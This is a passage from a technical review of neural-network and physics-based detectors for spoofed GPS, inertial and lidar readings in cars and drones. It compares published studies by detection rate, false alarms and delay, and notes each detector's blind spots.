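Other networks use measures of signal quality, such as signal strength, instead of raw pseudoranges. Their training data are also partly artificial. *A DATASET for GPS Spoofing Detection on Unmanned Aerial System* (Aissou, 2022) provides 13 features from eight receiver channels for training drone detectors. The genuine signals come from recordings made on top of a car driving at up to 60 miles per hour and, to imitate hovering, on three buildings of different heights. The three types of attack are simulated. A car does not bank like a drone, so the recordings lack the changes in signal strength that a tilting antenna causes.

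Cryptography could make part of this detection work unnecessary. Galileo, the European satellite system, now broadcasts authentication data that a receiver can check, and a protocol called Chimera is meant to do the same for GPS. However, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, most self-driving cars in use have older receivers that cannot process either (*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, 2026).

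### The motion of a car

Signal-based methods often need measurements or hardware that ordinary receivers lack. A motion-based detector needs only the reported positions and an independent record of the vehicle's motion. It compares the displacement between two GPS positions with the displacement calculated from speed and heading. Dasgupta and colleagues did this for cars in 2022, using an LSTM to predict the displacement and a separate check on turns. DeepPOSE, which Jiang, Wu and Xin published the same year, also used a recurrent network.

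Mohammadi and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with the small forecaster described earlier, which raises an alarm when GPS differs from the prediction by more than 1.79 metres of displacement or 2.91 metres per second of speed. A comparison of the two speeds then identifies the attack:

- In an overshoot attack, GPS reports that the car is standing still while the speedometer shows that it is moving.
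- In a stop attack, the car is standing still while GPS reports movement.
- In a turn-by-turn attack, both show movement but the displacements differ, as they would if the false position followed another road.

They simulated each type of attack 25 times, with random sizes and durations, by altering the GPS data of five real drives. For overshoot and stop attacks, they avoided sudden changes in the reported speed to make detection harder. The detector caught all readings from turn-by-turn attacks, 99.2 per cent from overshoot attacks and 98.9 per cent from stop attacks. It raised no false alarms in the overshoot and stop tests, but wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of normal readings in the turn-by-turn tests. These false alarms are odd because the thresholds were high enough to produce none on clean data. Perhaps the detector flags a genuine reading when an attack ends because the position jumps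 back.

The time between displacements determines how strict the thresholds are. The data set has 100 readings a second, and the network predicts the displacement over ten of them. If the detector runs at that rate, each displacement covers a tenth of a second, and an error of 1.79 metres means a speed error of about 18 metres per second. The speed threshold would then catch most attacks long before the displacement threshold did. The small repeated shifts of 1.41 metres would also be obvious, since they would add 14 metres per second to the speed calculated from the positions.

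Sabir and colleagues designed their detector for attacks that never produce a large error at any one moment. The full formula for its running sum, described earlier, is

a_t = max(0, ρ a_(t−1) + q_t)

where q_t is the latest excess over the normal level and margin. The factor ρ, at most 1, determines how fast old evidence fades. At each time step, the network receives nine numbers: the residual in two directions, its rate of change, the rate at which that changes (again in two directions each), the excess q_t, the logarithm of the running sum plus one, and a 0 or 1 that indicates whether a valid comparison was possible.

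The network sorts these numbers into three groups, which describe the current disagreement, how it has recently changed and how long it has lasted. It converts each group into values between 0 and 1, shares some information between the groups, and multiplies the corresponding values. Three values of 0.9 give a product of 0.73, but if one of them is only 0.1, the product drops to 0.08. A bump in the road may cause a large, sudden disagreement, but the product stays small because the disagreement does not last.

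The last part of the network is a "liquid" memory, which means that its speed of response varies with the input. At each step, the memory moves by a fraction γ of the smoothed difference between its present content and the new evidence:

γ = 1 − exp(−δ/τ)

Here δ is the time since the last reading, and the network computes τ from the current evidence. If readings are one second apart, the fraction is 63 per cent when τ is 1 second and about 10 per cent when τ is 10 seconds. The memory can therefore respond quickly to some patterns and slowly to others, whereas the cumulative sum test treats every residual the same way.

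Sabir and colleagues trained the network on part of AV-GPS, a collection of car data from normal and spoofed driving. They chose the alarm threshold using a second part of Dataset-1, the largest of the three sets in AV-GPS, and kept all settings fixed for the tests.

| Test data | F1 score | False alarm rate | Attacks detected | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-1, held-out part | 91.4% | 0.3% | all | 3.5 s |
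| Dataset-2 | 95.7% | 1.3% | 3 of 4 | 19 s |
| Dataset-3 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 2 of 2 | 35 s |

The detector had its highest F1 score on Dataset-2, even though it missed an entire attack there. F1 is calculated from individual readings rather than whole attacks, so a detector can score well by flagging most of the readings in long attacks even if it misses a short one. The network was trained five times from different random starting points and had the same detection rate of 75 per cent in every run, so the choice of starting point does not explain the miss.

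Dataset-3 is a single drive of 636 readings with two attacks. The neural detector took 16 seconds to detect one attack and 54 seconds to detect the other, and it had two episodes of false alarms. A conventional detector based on a Kalman filter took 22 and 29 seconds and had no false alarms. One drive is not enough to rank the two methods, but these results give no reason to prefer the neural detector.

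The liquid network's advantage over other learned detectors is clearer, though it depends on the test. On Dataset-1, Sabir and colleagues gave the same nine inputs to XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, which reached a higher F1 score of 93.0 per cent but took 14.5 seconds to detect an attack. A simple recurrent network almost matched the liquid network's F1 score on that dataset, but on Dataset-3 it wrongly flagged 91 per cent of normal readings, against 12.7 per cent for the full liquid network design. The more elaborate structure seems to matter mainly when the data differ from those used in training.

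Removing the running sum cut recall on Dataset-1 from 85 to 12 per cent and increased the mean delay to 166 seconds. Removing the rates of change increased recall to 98 per cent, but also increased false alarms to 33 per cent. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 eliminated false alarms on Dataset-1 but lengthened the delay from 3.5 to 15.5 seconds.

### The motion of a drone

A car can measure its speed from its wheels, without GPS. Many drones have no equally good reference, which is one reason developers forecast a drone's path from its previous path. MSSTP-OAD, the forecaster that Uncrewed Systems describes, works this way and has the weakness noted earlier. It is an LSTM for the ArduPilot autopilot, trained on simulated straight flight, turns, climbs and loitering.

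Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye and colleagues at East Texas A&M University and the University of Colorado Colorado Springs left GPS data out of their November 2026 drone study (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). They presented it at WATCH 2026, a workshop on analytics, telemetry and cybersecurity announced for 15 to 19 November in The Hague, alongside a major computer security conference (Cafaro, 2026, *WATCH 2026 CfP*).

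The researchers used a public data set of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, while others gave it false coordinates that changed over time. The researchers kept 22 whole flights for testing, because a random split can put short stretches of the same flight in both the training and test data. They compared eight models, some trained from scratch and some pretrained on time series from other fields. For the pretrained models, they used the flight records to train a separate classifier that labels short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal.

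The pretrained models were among the best, which surprised the project's leader, Jinoh Kim. Chronos, the forecaster that Tsai and colleagues used on their test car, scored 97.5 per cent from only ten consecutive readings. Harrison's description of the measure matches the F1 score, not accuracy. If 54 in every 96 test windows were abnormal, the same proportion as among the flights, a detector that flagged every window would have an F1 score of 72 per cent.

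Kim compares the method to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed, direction and elapsed time. But dead reckoning exposes a false position only when its estimate is compared with the reported position, which this detector does not receive. The detector presumably recognises how a drone moves once its autopilot starts correcting for an error that does not exist. If so, it could detect an attack only after the drone had started to respond, and it might miss one that barely changed the flight. The speed and direction may also come from a state estimator that already uses GPS, in which case traces of the false signal would reach the network indirectly.

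The result is still encouraging, because the flights and the spoofing were real and the test flights were new to the models. But many windows come from the same few flights, and if the team divided the flights evenly, only about a dozen of the 22 were spoofed. The researchers used recordings and have yet to run the detector on a drone in flight.

### The scene in front of the camera

A camera can provide evidence of where the vehicle is, which motion sensors cannot. DeepSIM, a 2020 spoofing detector for drones cited by Zelinka and colleagues, matched the drone's view with satellite imagery. A car can similarly compare its camera images with a detailed map. Such maps are expensive and need frequent updates, and the match becomes less reliable when the light, weather or season changes. Visual odometry, which measures a vehicle's motion from one image to the next, needs no prior map but accumulates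 errors over long distances.

Aldeen and colleagues use the camera for a coarser comparison. Their detector determines whether the car is going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still, and checks whether GPS implies the same manoeuvre. It uses a vision-language model, a large network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Each query contains up to 12 images from 4 seconds of driving and a sentence describing how the car's speed, forward acceleration and rate of turn changed during that time.

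They started with two existing models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and NVILA-8B-Video. Without further training, these identified the manoeuvre correctly in only 32 and 23 per cent of cases, about as often as random guessing among four options. Training on images and sensor data together from the start also failed, because the large adjustments prompted by the images damaged the model's ability to read the numbers. They therefore divided the training into three stages:

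1. They trained only the part that processes images, on clips of driving, and left everything else unchanged.
2. They froze the image part and trained the language model and the adapter that connects the two, using descriptions of how the car's speed changed.
3. They trained all parts together on images, sensor sentences and the correct manoeuvre.

The training data consisted of 820 short, overlapping windows from drives in Tokyo, all without spoofing. The test drives took place in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with a different camera and traffic on the other side of the road. With the sensor sentence alone, the two models identified 86 and 82 per cent of manoeuvres correctly. Adding images raised both to 95 per cent.

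Aldeen and colleagues altered the recorded GPS coordinates to simulate three attacks. In the wrong-turn attack, GPS showed a left turn where the car turned right, or the reverse, and the false track followed real roads. In the overshoot attack, the reported position froze while the car drove on. In the stop attack, the position drifted by about 20 metres while the car stood still. The detector caught all 10 wrong turns and all 20 windows of the stop attack. It caught 56 of the 60 overshoot windows with LLaVA and 53 with NVILA.

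These numbers are so small that a detector that caught only 74 per cent of wrong turns would still catch ten out of ten about once in 20 tries. The F1 scores of 94 and 95 per cent in the paper's abstract refer to recognising manoeuvres, not spoofing, and the attack tests include no false alarm rate. There is some reason to expect false alarms, because the program that derives turns from GPS registers a turn whenever the car moves to a new section of road on the map, and classifies it only as left or right. Maps commonly divide a straight road into sections at junctions, so the program could register a turn when a car drives straight across a junction, while the model correctly reports that the car is going straight.

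It is also unclear how much the vision-language model contributes to detecting the other two attacks. The detector first compares GPS speed with wheel speed, much as Mohammadi and colleagues do, and uses the model only to confirm a lasting disagreement. In eight of the windows with an overshoot attack (three with LLaVA and five with NVILA), the model wrongly identified the moving car as stopped. The speed comparison alone might have detected the attack in those windows. Checking the camera images as well can reduce false alarms, but Aldeen and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

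A query takes about half a second on a server with powerful graphics processors, which is too slow to run the model on every window. The detector therefore reuses the previous answer if speed and rate of turn have barely changed over the last three segments of the drive. This check takes about a millionth of a second and reduced the number of queries to 559 out of 3,999 (14 per cent), and the average time per window to between 65 and 73 milliseconds. The average is somewhat misleading, however, because the slow queries occur when the car begins a manoeuvre, which is when a false position can do the most harm. The model also needs 14 to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, and nobody has yet shown that it runs on a car's own computer.

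### What each kind of evidence misses

A signal-based detector has difficulty with forgeries whose pseudoranges all agree with one another. Receivers have long checked for contradictions between satellites, but according to Aldeen and colleagues, a capable attacker can pass this check by making all the false distances fit one false position. Unusually strong signals may still reveal the attack. In cities, though, reflections from buildings make genuine signals vary so much in strength that a strict test raises many false alarms. A car with several antennas can determine the direction a signal comes from, which is harder to forge, but few cars have them. If many vehicles train a network jointly, an attacker may also poison its training data.

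Motion-based detectors compare displacements, so a constant position error cancels out. Suppose a false signal moves the reported position 50 metres to the north and then follows the car exactly. The residual is large for one reading and close to zero afterwards, although the position remains 50 metres wrong. The detector therefore has to catch the initial jump, but there is no jump if the error was already present when the vehicle started. An attacker can also avoid the jump by making the position drift more slowly than the errors of the motion sensors. Drones in a swarm can also compare positions with one another, but *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) identifies a blind spot in swarm detection too.

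The vision-language detector misses any false position that leaves the manoeuvre unchanged. A 3-metre error can place a car in the wrong lane while both GPS and the camera show it driving straight. Slow drift also keeps speed and rate of turn steady, so the program does not query the model again. Aldeen and colleagues suggest forcing a query at regular intervals and adding lane detection and lane-level map matching. Only the lane checks could catch these errors, because a new query about the manoeuvre would produce the same answer.

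The detectors for cars also need correct readings from sensors other than GPS. Sabir and colleagues exclude attacks that falsify GPS and the motion sensors together, and Aldeen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the camera, speedometer or gyroscope. An attacker who can disturb the gyroscope could make a false GPS track agree with the measured turns, or make a genuine one look false.

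## How do neural networks recognise false inertial readings?

Most detectors of false GPS use the IMU as a trusted reference. To check the IMU itself, a detector needs another reference, usually the commands that the flight controller sends to the motors. If the motors should be rolling a drone to the left but the gyroscope shows a roll to the right, the gyroscope reading may be false. Researchers have made this comparison with equations of motion, neural networks and a combination of both. All of these detectors have far less time to detect a false reading than those that check GPS.

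### The time available

False GPS signals usually take seconds or minutes to lead a vehicle off course. According to Zhang and colleagues, the control loops that keep a drone on its path run 100 to 250 times a second, and the loop that keeps it level runs about 400 times a second. A false gyroscope reading goes directly into the levelling loop, so the motors respond to it within a few thousandths of a second.

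For false inertial readings, the detection delay matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose a gyroscope falsely reports a steady rotation of 1 radian (57 degrees) per second. If nothing corrects the error, the drone's estimate of its tilt is wrong by 11 degrees after 0.2 seconds and by 57 degrees after one second. Other sensors slow the growth of this error, but an alarm that takes several seconds, as many GPS alarms do, may come after the drone has crashed.

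Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, measured how much sensor delay a drone can tolerate by connecting a real flight controller to a simulated drone and delaying the readings. The drone needed gyroscope readings within 24 milliseconds, a delay of about six readings, but could tolerate accelerometer readings up to 2.8 seconds old. These limits apply to software that processes the readings before the controller uses them. A detector that runs alongside the controller does not delay the readings, but the drone flies on false data until the detector raises an alarm, and then still has to recover.

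### The traces of interference

A drone's gyroscope contains a tiny mass that vibrates constantly in one direction. When the drone turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the sensor measures this movement. Sound can push the mass sideways too. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues found that some gyroscopes popular in commercial drones resonate at audible as well as ultrasonic frequencies, and that an attacker could use this to incapacitate a drone.

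The false vibration is much faster than the rate at which the controller reads the sensor, so it appears in the data as a slower one. This effect, called aliasing, also makes a filmed wheel seem to turn slowly. A vibration of 5,040 hertz completes just over 20 cycles between readings taken 250 times a second, so it appears as one of 5,040 − 20 × 250 = 40 hertz. Flight software normally removes such oscillations with a low-pass filter, which lets only slow changes through.

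Jeong and colleagues found that false signals can crash drones despite filtering because a real controller does not read its sensors at perfectly regular intervals. On an actual drone, the timing varied by about 100 microseconds, which spread the false signal over many frequencies, including the low ones that the controller acts on. In simulation, a variation of 80 microseconds was enough to crash a drone with a disturbed gyroscope, and 6 microseconds with a disturbed accelerometer. The false signal that remains after filtering looks like random noise and can be stronger than the genuine signal.

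Interference can also produce a constant offset, so the sensor reads steady rotation or acceleration. Xiao and colleagues explain that a strong signal can exceed an amplifier's range, and if the amplifier clips one side of the signal more than the other, the average shifts. Electromagnetic interference can enter through the wiring, which acts as an antenna, and amplifiers can turn it into an offset too.

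Ordinary flight produces patterns similar to those of false inertial readings. Propellers shake the IMU at many frequencies, temperature shifts a gyroscope's offset, and a gust rotates the drone without a command to the motors. Sharifi and colleagues warn that vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference in real flights of small drones can hide the signs of spoofing or cause false alarms.

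### Predictions from physics

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, built a detector without a neural network that later work has used as a baseline. It predicts the motion of a quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, from 12 equations for its position, speed, angles and rates of rotation. The equation for roll, or sideways tilting, is

dp/dt = U / I_x + q r (I_y − I_z) / I_x

Here p, q and r are the rates of roll, pitch and yaw, and U is the torque that the propellers exert to roll the drone. The three values of I are the drone's moments of inertia, which measure how strongly it resists rotation about each axis. The second term describes how pitch and yaw rotation affect the roll.

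For example, if U is 0.02 newton metres, I_x is 0.01 kilogram square metres and the drone is not rotating about the other axes, its roll rate should rise by 2 radians per second every second, or by 0.2 radians per second in a tenth of a second. If the gyroscope reports a rise of 0.7 radians per second over that time, the residual is 0.5.

These equations hold for any quadcopter, but mass, moments of inertia and propeller thrust differ between models. Quinonez and colleagues recorded several flights and adjusted these values until the equations matched the readings as closely as possible. In operation, an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear motion, predicts the next readings, and a cumulative sum test adds up each sensor's residuals.

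The researchers compared SAVIOR with a 2018 detector by Choi and colleagues, which used simpler linear equations and judged the residuals in fixed windows. On the drone, SAVIOR caught nearly all attacks with fewer than 2 per cent false alarms, while the older detector needed a false alarm rate of about 40 per cent to catch as many. SAVIOR also took less than 0.1 seconds to detect a gyroscope attack designed to stay below the older detector's threshold. It used about 5 per cent of the flight computer's processing time. In all these tests, software changed the readings, so the data lacked the irregular noise that real sound produces.

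SAVIOR's equations do not include wind, so a simulated gust that made the drone oscillate set off false alarms. Adding wind sensor measurements to the equations prevented these alarms, but many small drones have no wind sensor. The real drone flew without significant wind, so the low false alarm rate may not hold on a gusty day.

Quinonez and colleagues argue against replacing the equations with a neural network, because a network may learn movements that no real drone can make and its alarms do not explain what went wrong. These are good reasons to keep the equations, but they are weaker objections to a network that only corrects the equations' remaining error.

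### Learning what physics leaves out

Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024), in *AVMON*, added such a network. Their detector also starts with an extended Kalman filter and equations fitted to recorded drives or flights, and then makes three additions:

1. A genetic algorithm tunes the filter to the vehicle. It tries many settings for the assumed uncertainty of the predictions and the sensors, combines the best ones and repeats the process.
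2. A neural network with three hidden layers learns the difference between the filter's predictions and the actual readings in normal operation.
3. A change test follows the remaining residuals over time, giving less weight to older ones, and raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold.

The remaining residual is

r = y − ŷ − e

where y is the reading, ŷ is the filter's prediction and e is the error that the network expects. Suppose the filter predicts a position of 20 metres along a curve and the sensor reports 21.5 metres. If the network has learned that the filter usually falls 1.4 metres short in such a curve, the residual shrinks from 1.5 metres to 0.1 metres. The developer can then set a lower alarm threshold without causing more false alarms.

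Abdo and colleagues measured how much the first two additions improved position predictions.

| Method | Closed-loop track, average error | Closed-loop track, largest error | Straight track, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1.77 m | 8.92 m | 0.08 m |
| Tuned filter | 1.06 m | 6.46 m | 0.04 m |
| Tuned filter and network | 0.16 m | 0.49 m | 0.03 m |

On the closed-loop track, tuning reduced the average error by 40 per cent, and the network removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. The filter approximates curved motion with short straight steps, which works poorly in sharp turns. The network can learn how the vehicle usually behaves in those turns. On the straight track, the network had little error left to correct.

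Abdo and colleagues tested AVMON in a driving simulator, on a small remote-controlled car, and on a real flight controller connected to a simulated drone. It caught all GPS, IMU and gyroscope attacks on the drone, with an average delay of 0.2 seconds. As in SAVIOR's tests, the attacks changed the data in software. In simulated wind and rain, AVMON raised fewer false alarms than SAVIOR because its network had learned some of the effects of weather. Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that the network's corrections may become less accurate in conditions missing from the training data. The network also takes sensor readings as input, so a false reading could distort the correction.

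In a direct comparison, AVMON detected attacks an average of 0.6 seconds sooner than SAVIOR, or 0.3 seconds sooner without the change test. It caught almost all attacks on the drone with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent, whereas SAVIOR would have needed a rate of more than 30 per cent to match it. This is hard to reconcile with the rate below 2 per cent that Quinonez and colleagues reported for SAVIOR, although both results may be correct, since the rate depends on the flights, the attacks and the tuning of the filter. However, each team found that the earlier detector needed a false alarm rate of 30 to 40 per cent to match the team's own, and a team has more reason to tune its own method carefully than a rival's, so an independent test is needed to rank the detectors.

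AVMON's average delay of 0.2 seconds is short for a detector, but long enough for the drone's innermost control loop to run 80 times. The detector works in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it has to infer any oscillation faster than 5 hertz from distorted samples or from the drone's response. Each calculation for the drone takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 7.5 without the network, so the program could not check every reading that the innermost loop uses.

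### Networks that replace false readings

Some researchers have also used networks to keep the vehicle under control during an attack. PID-Piper, which Dash and colleagues published in 2021, uses an LSTM to calculate the commands the autopilot should be giving. If the autopilot's actual commands differ too much from these, the system raises an alarm and uses the LSTM's output to correct the vehicle's path.

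Abdo and colleagues tested how often predictions by PID-Piper and AVMON stayed within the alarm threshold. On sharply curved flights, 85.0 per cent of PID-Piper's predictions did, compared with 97.7 per cent of AVMON's. On gentler flights, the shares were 96.4 and 99.0 per cent. These figures do not measure the share of attacks caught. Abdo and colleagues suspect that PID-Piper does worse in sharp turns because it works without feedback, which allows errors to accumulate. They also warn that replacing sensor data with predictions could be dangerous. *ARMOR* (2025) continues this work with a learned controller meant to keep a drone flying even under kinds of sensor attack it was not trained on.

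Jeong and colleagues tried to restore corrupted readings. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a corrupted signal into a clean one. For training and testing, they recorded 360 pairs of corrupted and clean signals, each six minutes long, from simulated drones connected to a real flight controller. The network processes 256 readings at a time, or about one second of flight. In the test flights of one simulated drone, it reduced the typical gyroscope error on the roll axis from 2.83 to about 0.01 radians per second. On readings from a real flight with simulated interference, the error fell only to 0.10. In a test with a flying drone and real sound, the error fell from 0.71 to 0.044.

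Restoring the data during flight was harder. The simulated drone reached all its waypoints with restored accelerometer readings and crashed without them. With restored gyroscope readings, it soon began to oscillate and crashed. The network ran on a separate computer, and sending the data there and back took 30 milliseconds, 6 more than the drone could tolerate. When Jeong and colleagues delayed genuine gyroscope readings by the same amount, the drone oscillated similarly, so the delay alone could explain the failure. They suggest running the network aboard the drone, which would avoid most of this delay.

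*Banshee* (2026), a study of acoustic attacks on stabilised cameras, rejects learned noise filters for real-time stabilisation because large models respond too slowly. It suggests instead comparing the gyroscope's readings with the camera's motion, calculated from successive images. This check does not have to sit between the sensor and the controller.

### Comparing the IMU with propeller sound

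*SOUNDBOOST* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) uses propeller noise as an independent check on the IMU readings. A drone that accelerates upwards, for example, spins its propellers faster and becomes louder. Four microphones on the drone record this sound, and the software splits each half-second into its component frequencies. A neural network then uses these to predict the drone's acceleration in three directions. In normal flight, the differences between these predictions and the IMU readings roughly follow a bell curve. The detector raises an alarm if their distribution changes significantly.

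The training data came from 36 normal flights with different manoeuvres, in calm and windy weather. The test of the IMU detector used 20 flights, half of them with software-generated attacks on the gyroscope or accelerometer while the drone hovered. The detector caught all ten attacks after an average of 2.3 seconds and wrongly flagged one of the ten normal flights. With only ten normal flights, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

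The false alarm came from a drone that was flying unsteadily because its battery was nearly empty. The detector uses sound to predict acceleration but not the rate of turn, so a false gyroscope reading need not contradict its prediction directly. The detector may instead be responding to the unsteady flight that follows a false reading, but unsteady flight can also have harmless causes.

A delay of 2.3 seconds is about 900 cycles of the stabilising loop. Wang and colleagues intend SoundBoost mainly for finding out which sensor gave false readings after an incident, where the delay matters little. The attacks in the test were too weak to crash the drone, but a stronger one might have crashed it before the alarm.

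### Physics, network or both

Networks that replace physics-based models have the weakest record as detectors. Wang and colleagues used real flights with GPS spoofing to test an LSTM that had learned a drone's normal control behaviour. It flagged 13 of 19 spoofed periods (68 per cent), but also 22 of 30 normal ones (73 per cent). Kim and colleagues' forecaster also raised false alarms, at lift-off and landing.

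Detection based on physics alone also has clear limits. In the same GPS test, the best version of Choi and colleagues' linear method caught only 5 of the 19 attacks and raised 3 false alarms in 30 normal periods. SAVIOR's more exact equations should do better, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

The hybrid therefore has the best evidence. AVMON's position errors show how much the network helps in turns, and its reported detection rate is high, with few false alarms. The hybrid's lead over physics alone is still uncertain because it depends on one team's comparison and on attacks made in software. On straight routes in calm air, SAVIOR may do nearly as well, and its alarms are easier to explain. All three approaches can miss slow drift for a long time, a weakness that *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) attributes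 to residual-based detectors in general.

Even quick detection helps only if the drone can switch to other sensor data. In their test with real sound, Jeong and colleagues kept the drone in the air by using a second IMU whose gyroscope resonated at a different frequency. Comparing two such gyroscopes could expose an attack on either one without a neural network. However, the two accelerometers on the same flight controller resonated at similar frequencies, so the sound disturbed both at once.

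## How do neural networks recognise fake and missing objects in lidar data?

Lidar spoofing detectors test whether the objects in a scan are physically plausible. A drone's expected gyroscope readings can be roughly predicted from its motor commands, but a car has no similar way to predict which objects its lidar should find. A solid car blocks laser beams, so the area behind it is empty in the scan. It also returns more points the closer it is, and it cannot appear from nowhere. False points usually break at least one of these rules. Some detectors apply the rules with fixed formulas, and others use a neural network that learns them. Researchers designed nearly all of these detectors to find fake objects, but a recent attack on moving cars hides real ones.

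### Why a few false points can pass for a car

Each lidar point consists of three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the echo. The object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a category, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. Baidu's Apollo 5.0 first projects the points onto a map seen from above, PointPillars sorts them into vertical columns, and PointRCNN processes them directly.

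A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points in KITTI, a data set recorded on drives in Karlsruhe, but 60 false points were enough to make an older version of Apollo detect a car there. Networks also have to recognise real cars that return very few points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another car. To find out whether this explains the weakness, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars directly in front of the lidar, with nothing in between. All three networks still detected every car, and the confidence score changed by less than 10 per cent in 99.5 per cent of cases. The result was much the same for 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away.

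The networks could recognise a partly hidden car but had not learned that something must be hiding it. Sun and colleagues explain that convolutional layers respond to small neighbourhoods, which usually don't include both the hidden car and the one in front of it. Designers also make the networks insensitive to location so that they recognise a car at any distance. In simulated attacks with more than 60 false points, all three networks detected a fake car more than 80 per cent of the time.

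When Sun and colleagues added fake cars to the training data, the attack's success rate on PointPillars fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent, and the network became much worse at finding real cars that were hard to see. The network could not learn to reject the fakes without also rejecting real cars that look the same. A separate check can use information that the object detector ignores.

### Fake objects and hidden objects

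Checks for fake objects usually test whether each box from the object detector contains a real object. They miss hidden objects, which have no box, so a defence has to search the rest of the scan to find them.

A check that discards boxes can also remove real objects. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, consider this risk small because of the tracking module. In a typical system running at 30 frames a second, the tracker adds an object after 6 detections in a row (0.2 seconds) but drops it only after 60 missed frames (2 seconds). The tracker therefore keeps a real car that the check deletes from a few frames. This argument assumes that the errors are scattered. A car that remains half hidden behind a van could fail the check in every frame, so the tracker would never add it.

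### Beams that pass through the object

Sun and colleagues' detector, CARLO, tests whether laser beams pass through a supposed car. It takes all the beams heading towards the box and counts the points in front of it, inside it and behind it:

g = N_behind / (N_front + N_inside + N_behind)

Suppose 2,000 beams head towards the box. If a real car stops 1,900 of them and the other 100 hit something behind it, g is 0.05. If the car is fake, made up of 60 false points, and the other 1,940 beams reach the road and buildings behind, g is 0.97.

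This test takes about 5 milliseconds per box, but points from the ground make real and fake cars harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore uses it only to classify the clear cases. For the rest, it divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and computes the share of cells that beams crossed without hitting anything. That takes about 100 milliseconds per car, but CARLO does it for so few cars that the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

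Both tests depend on boxes produced by a neural network, but neither uses a network of its own. On KITTI scans with simulated fake cars, CARLO caught about 95 per cent of the fakes, and at least 99.5 per cent of its alarms were right. The real cars it wrongly flagged were all at least 40 metres away.

Sun and colleagues also designed sequential view fusion, a network that learns for itself how objects block lidar beams. It projects the scan into the lidar's field of view, where a partly hidden car and the car hiding it appear side by side. One network estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and the object detector receives these probabilities along with the points. The attack's average success rate fell to 2.3 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent with CARLO. However, the developer has to retrain the whole object detector, which then performs slightly worse on real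 cars.

### Shadows

Beams that hit a car never reach the road behind it, so the scan should contain an empty area shaped like a shadow. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scans by hand and found such a shadow behind 597 of them. Their detector calculates where the shadow should be and looks for points inside it. The length of the shadow is

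l = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the height of the lidar. With the lidar at 2 metres, a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away casts a shadow 24 metres long.

Shadow-Catcher examines only the first 20 centimetres above the road, because branches and signs often put stray points higher up. It weights each point and averages the weights to get an anomaly score. Points close to the object or along the middle of the shadow get the most weight, since points near the edge may fall inside the shadow only because its estimated outline is slightly wrong. If the score is too high, a small classifier uses the clusters of points to determine whether the object is fake or an attacker has placed false points in a real object's shadow.

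The test used 600 KITTI scans with fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead. Shadow-Catcher caught 94 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent of real objects, taking 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. But Hau and colleagues used the exact boxes from the data set's labels, not boxes from an object detector. Less exact boxes would make the expected shadow less accurate.

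The method also has a limited range. Hau and colleagues assume an attacker can produce up to 200 false points. A real car returns an average of 2,040 points at 5 to 10 metres but only 208 at 20 to 25 metres, and a pedestrian returns about 207 at 10 to 15 metres. So beyond about 10 metres, the attacker may have enough points to create a fake object with a convincing shadow. This is a serious limitation, because Zhang and colleagues consider a moving fake object at medium range more feasible than one right in front of the car.

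### Density learned by a network

Xiao, Pan and colleagues found that the density of points on real cars is roughly inversely proportional to distance, while forged cars can be both close and sparse. A fixed rule based on this difference would also reject real cars that are partly hidden, so the team trained a small network, the local objectness predictor, to learn which combinations of distance and density occur on real objects.

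The program divides the scene into vertical columns 1 metre square and takes up to 1,024 points from each. It describes every point with seven numbers: its three coordinates, its intensity, its distance from the lidar and its offset from the column's centre in two directions. A standard point-cloud network then classifies each column by whether it contains part of a real object. The program discards a detected object if no more than half of the columns in its box are classified as real (60 per cent in a stricter version).

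Judging parts separately helps because attackers generally try to raise the confidence score of the whole object, and its individual parts often look less like a car. The training labels come from the boxes around real objects in KITTI, so the network needs no examples of attacks. It learns to tell parts of objects from background such as road and walls, and it can reject a fake only if most of the fake's columns resemble background.

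Xiao, Pan and colleagues tested three attacks on three object detectors. In most cases, the predictor removed at least 70 per cent of the fake cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30 per cent for a similar drop in normal performance. They do not report a false alarm rate like those of the other detectors. On scans without attacks, the share of detected cars that were real rose by 2.8 to 7.1 percentage points, probably because the predictor also removed ordinary mistakes. CARLO similarly removed a flower bed that the network had mistaken for a car.

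They also installed the predictor in Apollo 6.0 and ran it in a driving simulator. The attack's success rate fell from 54 per cent to zero, while the time to process a scan rose only from 33 to 42 milliseconds. An earlier version that checked every column took more than a second. The car braked hard for no reason in 2 of 15 trials without the predictor and in none with it. These trials are too few to show an effect on braking, since a car with the same risk as before would complete 15 trials without braking hard about 12 per cent of the time.

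### Movement between scans

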